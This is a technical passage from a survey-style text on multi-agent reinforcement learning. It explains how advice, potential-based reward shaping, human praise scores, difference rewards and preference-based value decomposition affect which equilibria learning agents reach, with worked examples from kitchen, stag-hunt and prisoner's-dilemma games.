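$$Q^j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q^j(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r^j + \gamma\, Q^j(s',a')\big],$$

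where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $r^j$ is the reward just received, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and joint action. The probabilities of following advice and of acting at random both shrink steadily to zero, so the agents do the last part of their learning alone.

How far should an agent trust its adviser at the start? Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues suggest a trial period before training. If $C$ is the average total reward in a trial with the adviser, $C_{\text{random}}$ the result with random advice, and $C_{\max}$ the highest possible total, the starting probability of following advice is

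$$p_0 = \frac{C - C_{\text{random}}}{C_{\max} - C_{\text{random}}}.$$

The agent's trust in the adviser ranges from none for a random adviser to complete for a perfect one. For example, with hypothetical totals of 120, 20 and 220, the agent starts by following the adviser half the time.

The trial estimates what an agent would earn if every agent followed the adviser. Suppose the agent's table gives one joint action a value of 1.8 and the other three a value of 0. The state is then worth 1.8 if the adviser firmly recommends that joint action to both agents, and a quarter of that, 0.45, if it tells each agent to choose its action by coin toss.

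Some single-agent methods instead base trust in an adviser on consistency, and lower it when the adviser suggests different actions in the same state. This can penalise good advice in a game. At the randomised equilibrium of the small kitchen, for example, the right advice to a cook is "onions" 60% of the time and "dishes" the other 40%.

So the agents learn how far to trust an adviser, but only before the main training starts, and they use a single level of trust for the whole game. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues mention a fire model that does badly in extreme downslope winds. An agent using their method would trust it as much in those winds as in calm weather. The formula also needs the highest possible reward as an input, and designers rarely know it. Like the salad method, it judges messages by a reward function that must be correct.

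*Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies several advisers in general-sum games, describes a single-agent method called two-level Q-learning that rates advisers separately in each state. One table holds ratings for actions and a second holds ratings for advisers. An adviser's rating in a state is the value of the action it suggests there. The agent usually follows the adviser with the highest rating, or its own policy if that rates higher. The ratings are unreliable early in training, when the agent doesn't yet know what any action is worth and most needs advice.

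Because advice fades and never enters the rewards, the game has the same equilibria with or without it. But advice can still determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose the advisers in the small kitchen start by sending A to the dishes and B to the onions. Both cooks learn that this split gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 3. When the advice stops, A expects B to fetch onions, so its best reply is to keep fetching dishes, and B reasons the same way about A. With the opposite advice, they would have settled into the opposite roles, and A would earn 3 instead of 2 for as long as the game goes on.

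## Reward shaping with one agent and with many

Fading advice does not change a game's equilibria because it does not change the rewards. A designer can also add feedback to the rewards without changing the equilibria, but only if the added amounts have a particular form. Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it easily goes wrong. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recall a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. An extra reward that seemed reasonable taught the agent to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

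### Why the added terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that makes such loops worthless. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

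If $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is the number of onions in the pot, a cook earns 1 point for each onion added and loses 3 for taking out the finished three-onion soup. The shaping rewards over a full round of cooking therefore sum to zero, but the cook is still rewarded for each onion along the way.

To prove this in general, take any trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted extra rewards:

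$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice with the factor $\gamma^t$, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In a game that runs forever, it shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

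The onion reward that Wang and colleagues gave the red chef fails this test because the chef loses points at every step for its distance from the onion. If the potential were minus the distance, the chef would instead gain a point for each square it moved closer and lose one for each square it moved away. If it started five squares away, its extra rewards would total exactly 5 by the end of the episode, whatever it did.

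### The same proof for a Markov game

The cancellation doesn't depend on who caused the moves from state to state. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used this to extend the theorem to Markov games. Each agent $i$ can have its own potential $\Phi_i$, or none. For every joint policy $\pi$, the shaped value is

$$\tilde V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = V_i^{\pi}(s_0) - \Phi_i(s_0).$$

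The shift is the same for every policy agent $i$ could switch to, so every joint policy keeps its Nash gap, and the set of Nash equilibria doesn't change. The same argument applies to coarse correlated equilibria.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the same result differently and state that terminal states must have zero potential. Suppose the kitchen closes after 400 steps and the onions in the pot keep their potential. The cooks could then earn points by filling the pot too late to serve the soup. The discount factor in $F$ must also match the learner's, or the terms don't cancel.

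Lu and colleagues prove that the form is necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that any bonus that depends on the old and new states but isn't potential-based changes an equilibrium in some game. In their example, an agent can go from a first state to a last one directly or through a middle state. If the bonuses on the detour add up to 1 more than the bonus on the direct route, they can't be potential-based, because the total of potential-based bonuses depends only on where the agent starts and ends. If the ordinary reward is 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the direct route is better by 0.5 until the bonuses are added, which makes the detour better by 0.5.

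A particular game may tolerate other changes. In the small kitchen, for example, we could pay cook A 100 points whenever cook B fetches dishes. A gets the money whatever A does, so A's best replies stay the same. The necessity result matters to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the rest of the game. (Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number is also always safe, as Ng and colleagues point out.)

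### Shaping as a first guess

What does shaping do, if it leaves the best policies alone? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that it has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated returns. After each step it moves one entry toward the reward $r$ plus the best estimate for the next state. With shaping, the entry moves in proportion to

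$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Now take a learner without shaping whose entries for each state $s$ start out higher by $\Phi(s)$. Its entry moves in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big],$$

which is the same number. The two tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Given the same experience, both learners choose each action with the same probability, as long as they choose by comparing entries. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this still holds when several agents learn at once.

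Potential-based feedback is thus a first guess about how good each state is. Lu and colleagues point out that the ideal guess would be the state's value at equilibrium, which nobody knows before solving the game. A poor guess slows learning for a single agent, and with several agents it can also change which joint policy they settle on. Devlin and Kudenko note that Michael Wellman and Junling Hu had already found this outcome to be highly sensitive to the agents' initial beliefs.

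A person watching the agents may also want to revise the guess. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, show that potentials can change during training if the extra reward is

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $s'$. If a state had a potential of 3 when the agent entered it and the person has since raised it to 5, the agent pays back 3 on leaving. The terms cancel as before. Starting estimates can't reproduce this version, because they would have to anticipate the person's changes of mind.

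### Two equilibria that pay 4 and 3

If reward shaping preserves the set of optimal policies, a single agent that learns an optimal policy for the shaped reward has also learned one for the original reward. With several agents, preserving the set of equilibria doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach or how much reward they receive there.

In a two-step stag hunt, each of two hunters first walks to the forest or to the field, and then they hunt. If both are in the forest, they catch a stag and get 4 each. A hunter in the field catches a hare worth 3, whatever the other does, and a hunter alone in the forest gets 0. Both going to the forest is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to the field would get 3 instead of 4. Both going to the field is another, since a hunter who switched to the forest would get 0 instead of 3. In a third equilibrium, each goes to the forest with probability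 0.75.

A watcher now gives each hunter a potential of 4 in the watcher's favourite place and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 1$, a hunter gets 4 on arriving there and loses 4 after the hunt, so the feedback adds up to zero every day. The hunters use a simple form of Q-learning that sets an action's estimate to the reward just received plus the current estimate of what follows. All estimates start at zero. Both hunters try the forest on day 1 and the field on day 2, and after that each goes wherever its estimate is higher.

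| | Watcher favours the forest | Watcher favours the field |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the forest after day 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Estimate for the field after day 2 | 0 | 4 |
| From day 3 | Both go to the forest, and the estimate stays at 4 | Both go to the field, and the estimate falls to 3 |
| True daily reward for each hunter | 4 | 3 |

A hunter counts the 4 points as soon as it arrives but learns of the offsetting deduction only at the next step. By day 3 the estimate for the favoured place is accurate, but the hunters have already settled there.

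Exploration doesn't easily correct this. A hunter who tries the forest alone gets nothing, which confirms the low estimate. The hunters can find out that the forest is better only if both happen to try it on the same day. A single planner directing both hunters would eventually send them there together, so the misleading potential would only slow the planner down, but hunters who learn separately can lose a point a day indefinitely.

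### Experiments with several learners

In 2011, Devlin and Kudenko experimented with a coordination game based on one by Craig Boutilier. Agent 1's first move takes both agents either to a safe state, which leads to a reward of 9, or to a state where the reward is 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. The two agents learned separately by Q-learning for 100,000 episodes, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated each experiment 100 times.

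| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The agents coordinated and earned 10 in 72% of cases |
| Potentials favouring a match | They coordinated in 100% of cases |
| Potentials favouring a mismatch | They never coordinated and took the safe 9 |
| Plain bonuses favouring a mismatch | They learned to mismatch |

The plain bonuses were 10 for reaching the coordination state and 30 for a mismatch there, and neither was subtracted later. A mismatch then gives a total reward of 30, against 20 for a match and 9 for safety, so it becomes an equilibrium. With potentials, the agents never settled on a mismatch, however strongly the potentials favoured it.

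(The safe outcome is an equilibrium only if agent 2 would be hard to predict in the coordination state. If agent 2 chose one action there more than 95% of the time, agent 1 could expect more than 9 by going there and matching it.)

In this game the bad potentials reduced the agents' reward only from 10 to 9, but the loss would be larger in a game with a worse safe option. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) lowered the safe reward to 5 and used random potentials. Each agent drew a new potential for every state it entered, and the potentials never converged. Without shaping, the agents coordinated less than 10% of the time. They coordinated more often with random potentials, even when the draws favoured a mismatch.

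Those potentials contained no useful advice about coordination. They helped by changing how the agents explored, which led the agents to a different equilibrium. A study that credits human feedback with improving a team's final result should therefore compare it with random feedback of the same size. Otherwise, we can't tell whether the agents benefited from what the person knew or just from exploring differently.

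In a maze with a single agent, by contrast, random potentials only slowed learning. The agent still found the shortest route of 41 steps.

### A bonus for cooperating

Potential-based shaping can steer agents toward an equilibrium the game already has, but it can't create a new one. In a single-step game, it adds the same constant to an agent's reward for every joint action, so it can't change which action is best, even though people who praise an agent for cooperating usually want to do that.

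The prisoner's dilemma shows what can happen. Agent 1's reward comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Suppose a watcher gives agent 1 a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Agent 2's rewards haven't changed, so it still defects. In the new equilibrium, agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, with true rewards of 0 and 5.

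The praise has made agent 1 worse off and agent 2 much better off. The total has risen from 2 to 5, so someone watching only the team's score might think the feedback worked. A larger bonus for agent 1 doesn't help, because agent 2 will defect however often agent 1 cooperates.

Giving both agents the bonus of 1.5 isn't enough either. Each agent then does better by cooperating if the other defects, but by defecting if the other cooperates (5 against 4.5). The game has two equilibria in which one agent defects and the other cooperates, and a third in which each cooperates half the time. The bonus has to exceed 2 for both agents before mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

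Another way to change the game is to give each agent the sum of both agents' original rewards. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperating is better for agent 1 in both cases, and the same is true for agent 2, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

Sharing the sum doesn't solve every problem of this type. In the stag hunt, each hunter would get 8 if both went to the forest, 6 if both went to the field, and 3 if they separated. Both choosing the field is still an equilibrium, but the forest is now worth the risk if the other hunter goes there more than 37.5% of the time, down from 75%. Hunters who start by choosing at random would tend to move toward the forest, whereas with separate rewards they would tend to move toward the field. A shared sum also makes it harder for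 an agent to tell how much its own actions contributed, the problem difference rewards address.

If agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and remember earlier moves, cooperation can be an equilibrium even without shaping, and potentials can help the agents find that equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

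### What people's praise adds up to

A designer could give agents the scores people enter and hope that the scores are potential-based. With $\gamma = 1$, this is easy to check because potential-based rewards sum to zero along any route that ends where it began.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested this with virtual dogs. A dog was supposed to follow a path from one corner of a nine-tile grid to a house in the opposite corner without entering the garden. Participants watched 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats).

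Thirty-six of 39 participants created at least one loop that would reward the dog for going around repeatedly. Ho and colleagues checked this against the participants' own judgements of which combinations of treats, praise, scolding and shocks a dog would like. The scores for one six-step loop, which runs up the path, across, and back down through the garden, added up to 1.20 on average, so a dog seeking the most reward would keep circling and never go home.

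Ho and colleagues argue that people score this way because they use praise to communicate. A treat for a step along the path means "that was right", and the person expects the dog to understand this rather than look for ways to earn the treat again. The scores of 15 participants fitted that description closely. Another 16 mainly scored the tile the dog had stepped onto, so they praised a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

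A program could treat the tile scores as potentials by subtracting the score of the tile the dog leaves from the score of the tile it enters. That would remove the loops, but also most of the guidance. If all path tiles have the same score, moving from one to the next earns nothing, and the dog learns only to avoid the garden.

In the next experiments, participants trained one dog that appeared to improve over time. After it had followed the path perfectly for two days, the six-step loop still yielded 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days in a longer version, the average was 0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. So people reduce their praise as a learner improves, and with enough time this may remove a particular loop. But the scores for correct steps along the path were still about 0.43, far from zero. In a third set of experiments, the learners responded to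 the scores, some by trying to maximise them and others by treating them as messages. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people have a strong bias toward communication.

*Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* similarly reports that people expected a punishment that sends a clear message but causes the offender no loss to work as well as one that causes a loss.

Participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments taught one learner at a time on a very small grid, so the size of the loops may differ elsewhere. But the tendency is strong enough that a designer shouldn't assume scores are potential-based. With several agents, an unintended loop can also change what the other agents should do. If a cook keeps picking up the same dish to collect praise, its partner has to plan around a cook who never serves soup.

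### Reading scores as messages: TAMER and COACH

One remedy is to stop adding up future scores. TAMER, a method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, fits a model that predicts the person's score for each action. In the basic version, the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted score now, so it has no reason to plan a loop. A dog trained by someone who marks each move right or wrong would walk straight to the house. But if the person scored only the tile, the dog would see no difference between walking forward and walking back.

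Behboudian and colleagues describe variants of TAMER that use the predicted score to bias an agent that also learns from ordinary rewards. The researchers prefer to learn the long-term value of following advice, because an action that scores well now may lead to bad outcomes later.

COACH treats a score as the action's *advantage* over the agent's current behaviour, so praise for a correct step should fall to zero as the agent comes to take that step every time. In the dog experiments, praise did fall, by roughly 0.05 a day in the longer version, but the participants still gave 0.43 for steps that the dog always took. People seem to respond to the learner's current policy, but much less than COACH assumes.

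If people did score by advantage, their scores would be safe to add to the rewards. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the advantage of action $a$ is

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big] - V^{\pi}(s).$$

On average, this advantage is the ordinary reward plus a shaping term with $V^{\pi}$ as the potential. Adding it to the reward gives twice the reward plus the shaping term. Neither the doubling nor the shaping term changes the best policy. Along a loop with $\gamma = 1$, the potentials would cancel and leave only the ordinary rewards. The dog earns no reward around the garden, so a total of 1.20 can't come from advantages of this kind.

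In a game, accurate advantage scores can also keep agents in a bad equilibrium. Suppose both hunters always go to the field, and one tries the forest. It gets 0 instead of 3, so the step has an advantage of −3, and a watcher who scores by advantage would scold the hunter. To get the hunters to the stag, the watcher has to praise both of them for going to the forest, even though a hunter who goes there alone does worse.

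### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

A program that could convert any scores people give into potentials would be convenient. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so that advice can favour particular actions. The extra rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its estimates before it compares actions. Devlin and Kudenko expected this version to preserve equilibria in games too, but did not prove it.

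Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to make the conversion automatic. Let $R^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ be the person's score. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a potential by the rule

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \Phi(s,a) + \beta\big[-R^{\text{adv}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a learning rate. Once $\Phi$ has settled, the bracket is zero on average. The shaping reward $\gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ then equals the person's score on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this method left the best policy unchanged, and that the agent had nothing to add back if the potentials started at zero.

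The prisoner's dilemma shows why both parts can't be true. If cooperating has a score of 1.5, its potential settles at −1.5, and the agent gets a shaping reward of 1.5 for it. This is the same bonus as before, so it moves the equilibrium the same way.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in the proof. The agent has to add back the current potential rather than the initial one. In the example, this means subtracting 1.5 from the estimate for cooperating, which restores the original comparison. They confirmed the flaw on a grid of four squares with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The corrected version learned the shortest route, but the 2015 method never did, even with more exploration.

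However, when given good advice that rewarded moves toward the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. The potentials for good actions become more negative as learning goes on, and the agent adds back the latest value. Its estimates still reflect the smaller bonuses it received earlier, so good actions look worse than they are.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the rewards alone. The agent learns $Q$ from the task and $\Phi$ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

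$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a).$$

The weight $\xi$ falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. In the four-square grid, PIES found the shortest route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. It also sped up learning in a larger grid and in a task where a cart balances a pole.

Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly to reduce the weight based on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes with bad advice and about 50 with good advice. But a designer who knew that the advice was bad could ignore it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the related objection that an agent on a fixed schedule may spend too long on bad advice and too little time on good advice.

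These tests involved one agent. In a game, PIES could still determine which equilibrium the agents reach, like any advice that fades.

### Collecting potentials directly

A designer can also ask people for something that is already a function of the state, instead of converting scores. *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, demonstrated a potential-based method that let people advise a Mario-playing agent while it learned. Other methods build potentials from a plan or from intermediate goals. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Marek Grześ and Daniel Kudenko in which the potential depends on the agent's progress through a written plan. The rule for the potential is fixed once the state includes the agent's place in the plan, even though the potential seems to change during play. In the kitchen,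 the plan might be "onions, pot, dish, serve", with a higher potential at each stage.

The same review covers a more automatic method by Memarian and colleagues, which fits a per-step reward to rankings of the agent's behaviour and alternates between updating this reward and updating the policy. The designer doesn't have to write a potential, but the cancellation proof doesn't apply to the fitted reward unless the method also puts it into potential form.

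A vision-language model could also supply potentials, for example by rating each picture of the kitchen from 0 to 10 for how close the cooks are to serving a soup. If the picture shows everything relevant, the rating is a function of the state and can serve as a potential. The model may rate the same picture 6 one time and 7 another, but Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials still applies as long as the program stores the rating it used when the agents entered the state and subtracts that same number when they leave. If the model rates short video clips instead, the state has to include the recent past.

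If the ratings are put into potential form, a poor model can't change the equilibria, but it can still lead the cooks to a bad one. A rating of the whole kitchen gives both cooks the same extra reward, even when one did the work and the other stood in the way.

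## Deciding which agent the feedback is about

When one rating covers two cooks, the learner has to decide how much each cook contributed to it, and the ratings may not contain enough information to tell. For example, suppose two agents can each act well or badly, and each one who acts well adds 1 to the team's result. The only comparisons a person makes are between recordings in which both act well and recordings in which both act badly.

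The learner fits a reward of $w_1$ for good work by agent 1 and $w_2$ for good work by agent 2. The two kinds of recording differ in total reward by $w_1 + w_2$, so the labels determine only the sum. Here the sum is 2, so under Bradley-Terry the person picks "both well" 88% of the time. Each row of this table fits those labels equally well.

| Fitted rewards $w_1, w_2$ | Sum | Best action for agent 2 |
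|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | Act well |
| 2, 0 | 2 | Either |
| 3, −1 | 2 | Act badly |

More labels of the same kind can't distinguish between the rows, so the result often depends on a default setting. A common penalty on large weights selects the equal split because $1^2+1^2$ is less than $2^2+0^2$. It would select the same split even if agent 2 had contributed nothing. A central planner who controls both agents has the same problem, since the second row gives "only agent 1 acts well" the same score as "both act well".

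If the agents' contributions add up, one further comparison is enough. The returns for "only agent 1 acts well" and "only agent 2 acts well" differ by $w_1 - w_2$, and the sum and the difference together give both weights. The method can fail if contributions don't add up. For example, if the job is to carry a heavy pot that takes two, the return is 2 when both act well and 0 otherwise. Both recordings in the new comparison then have a return of 0, so the learner wrongly assigns each agent a weight of 1. It is safer to compare "both well" with each of the recordings in which a single agent slips. The returns then differ by 1 if contributions add up and by 2 for the pot. These recordings are the same one-agent departures that unilateral coverage requires.

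Credit also has to be assigned over time. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes *temporal* credit assignment, which means finding the action that earned the reward, from *structural* credit assignment, which means finding the agent that earned it. Solving one doesn't solve the other. If a person scores every step, the scores show when two cooks collided but not who walked into whom. A label for each agent, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, can show which agent is responsible but not at which step. If the agents share a reward, the labels can't separate the agents either, because they are all based on the same return.

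### One signal for the whole team

The simplest approach is to leave the credit undivided. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, train teams of language models on writing, coding, tool use and travel planning. An annotator, human or AI, compares two joint solutions, and a reward model $\hat R$ learns from the label. At each update, the program samples $G$ joint solutions $\tau^{(1)},\dots,\tau^{(G)}$ to the same task and calculates

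$$\hat A^{(g)} = \hat R(\tau^{(g)}) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g'=1}^{G}\hat R(\tau^{(g')}).$$

Every agent then becomes more likely to repeat its part of solutions with a positive $\hat A^{(g)}$ and less likely to repeat its part of the others. This can work because the agents' choices vary from sample to sample, so over many samples the effects of the other agents average out and an agent's own effect remains. The team performed nearly as well as teams trained on well-defined rewards.

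Averaging can't repair a reward model that gives agent 2 no credit. But this method keeps collecting labels on new play, which is likely to include recordings where only one agent does well. The method can also penalize agents for not acting on information they couldn't have. In one variant, the rival solutions came from a policy that saw all the information, while each agent in training saw only its own part. It did poorly in most of the domains, partly because the agents couldn't reproduce solutions that depended on information they lacked.

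With averaging, the number of samples needed to detect one agent's effect also grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. If 100 agents each act well half the time, one agent acting well adds 1 to the result, but the choices of the other 99 move it up or down by about 5 (one standard deviation).

### Difference rewards

A difference reward removes most of that noise. Let $G(z)$ be the team's result for the state and actions $z$, and $G(z_{-i})$ the result without agent $i$'s contribution. The agent receives

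$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

In the team of 100, an agent that acts well gets exactly 1, whatever the others do. In a one-step game, agent $i$ can't affect the subtracted term, so an action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's result by the same amount.

Devlin and colleagues tested this on a beach with five sections and 100 visitors. A section with $x$ visitors produces enjoyment of $x e^{-x/7}$, which is highest at seven visitors, and the team's result is the total over the five sections. The best arrangement puts seven visitors on each of four sections and crowds the remaining 72 onto the fifth. A visitor in the crowd could move to a quiet section.

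| Reward | Visitor stays | Visitor moves |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the visitor's own section | 0.002 | 2.551 |
| Total enjoyment | 10.303 | 10.280 |
| Difference reward | −0.000 | −0.024 |

The first reward draws the whole crowd to the quiet sections, which ruins them. The total and the difference reward are both 0.024 higher if the visitor stays. But the total also changes with every other visitor's choice, while the difference reward depends only on how many people share the visitor's section.

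In 30 runs of 20,000 episodes, agents that learned from their own section's enjoyment did poorly. Agents that learned from the total did significantly better, and those with difference rewards did better still. Adding potential-based shaping made learning from difference rewards 23.8 times faster in the one-step version, but the potentials assigned each visitor to a section in advance, which was nearly the solution. Another version used $G(z_{-i})$ itself as a potential, which needs no such knowledge and leaves the equilibria unchanged. It did better than the total alone but did not beat the total with handwritten potentials. No person gave feedback in these tests, because $G$ was a known formula.

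With human feedback, a designer could replace $G$ with a reward model fitted to comparisons and replace agent $i$'s action with a default one, such as standing still. This brings back the original ambiguity, because if the fitted model assigns all the credit to agent 1, agent 2's difference reward is 0 whatever it does. The method assumes that someone can calculate or judge what would have happened without the agent, and the data must support that judgement.

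A difference reward can fail over several steps, even when it is calculated exactly, if the comparison starts from the present state. Suppose either of two cooks, A and B, could serve a finished soup. If A serves it, A's difference reward is 0, because B would have served it otherwise. But if A first moves all the dishes out of B's reach, only A can serve the soup, so A gets credit for the full 20 points even though moving the dishes didn't help the team. To avoid this, the designer would have to replay the whole episode without A.

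### Dividing the team's value

Value decomposition doesn't need a replay. It divides the team's expected return among the agents while the learner is estimating it. *O-MAPL* writes the value of a joint action as

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a) = \sum_{i} w_i\, q_i(o_i,a_i) + b, \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $q_i$ is the agent's own value function. The team's value can't fall when an agent's own value rises. If the weights and $b$ don't depend on the actions, each agent can choose the action with the highest $q_i$, and together these choices maximise the team's value.

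To fit these functions to team preferences, the learner first expresses the reward in terms of them. The value of an action is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, so the reward is

$$R(s,a) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\big].$$

Here $V_{\text{tot}}$ is a smoothed maximum of $Q_{\text{tot}}$ over joint actions. The learner substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the values directly to the labels. The equation assigns credit over time, and the weighted sum divides it among the agents. When the mixture is linear, the fitting objective is concave in the agents' value functions, which makes training more stable. This concavity is lost with a two-layer mixing network.

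Each agent then learns by imitating the recordings, giving more weight to joint actions that were better for the team. The weight on each joint action is $\exp\big([Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a) - V_{\text{tot}}(s)]/\beta\big)$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the agents favour good joint actions.

This avoids the problem in the opening example but doesn't resolve it. Suppose that the data contain equally many recordings of "both well" and "both badly", that the fit scores the first 2 points higher, and that $\beta = 1$. Both agents then copy the good recordings about 7.4 times as heavily and act well 88% of the time. Agent 2 does so even if the fit gave agent 1 all the credit, because the weight depends on the joint action. For the same reason, agent 2 would also copy any useless habit that good teams happen to share.

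The tests covered 19 StarCraft battles, with 2,000 labelled pairs for each. A rule produced one set of labels by preferring recordings from the dataset with better play, and GPT-4o produced the other from descriptions of the game states. The win rates below are averaged over the 19 battles.

| Method | Rule labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| The same, with every weight fixed at 1 | 32.5% | 35.6% |
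| Imitating all preferred recordings | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Fitting a reward model first, then training | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Each agent learning separately from the team's labels | 22.8% | 26.6% |

Agents that each treated the team's label as feedback on their own play did worse than plain imitation. Learning a joint value as a simple sum added about nine or ten points, and learned weights added three more. With rule labels, O-MAPL beat the fixed weights in 16 of the 19 battles. The reported spread within a battle is often 20 points or more, so the evidence for learned weights is the pattern across battles rather than any single battle. On three simulated robots, with 1,000 pairs each, O-MAPL gained the most on Hopper, with a return of 1,114 against 890 for the next best method.

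None of the labels came from people, and the paper states that no human-labelled preference dataset existed for multi-agent learning. Like the opening example, the rule-based labels mostly compare recordings of a good team with recordings of a worse one.

Decomposition fails when the best action for one agent depends on what another does at the same time. In the small kitchen, fetching dishes is good for B if A fetches onions and bad if A fetches dishes, so no single value for "B fetches dishes" can be right. The best additive fit gives all four joint actions the same value. The practical version of O-MAPL lets the weights and $b$ depend on the joint action, so it can fit the table, but its imitation step can still fail to coordinate the cooks. If half the good recordings show one split of the jobs and half show the other, each cook learns to fetch onions half the time. Because the cooks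 choose independently, they pick the same job half the time. O-MAPL's consistency theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees the best imitation by agents who choose independently, not the highest return.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same decomposition for teams that learn during play and see only a final result. Their method gets preferences between pairs of episodes by comparing their results or by asking a language model to compare them. It then calculates how much better than expected the joint action was and uses this to train a shared value estimate. It also calculates how much better than expected each agent's own action was and uses this to train that agent's policy. Bui and colleagues report better final performance than their baselines on StarCraft and simulated robots.

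They also prove that the fitted reward approaches a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, provided that the episodes cover enough behaviour and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The opening example doesn't meet the first condition. The second doesn't hold when the program always prefers the episode with the higher return, because the labels then don't depend on how much higher the return is.

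More flexible reward models don't necessarily divide credit correctly among agents either. *Decoding Global Preferences* (2024) uses transformers to model how a team preference depends on different moments and different agents. In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted this model's predicted rewards against the true ones in a StarCraft battle and concluded that the model failed to recover the true rewards.

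### Labels that name an agent

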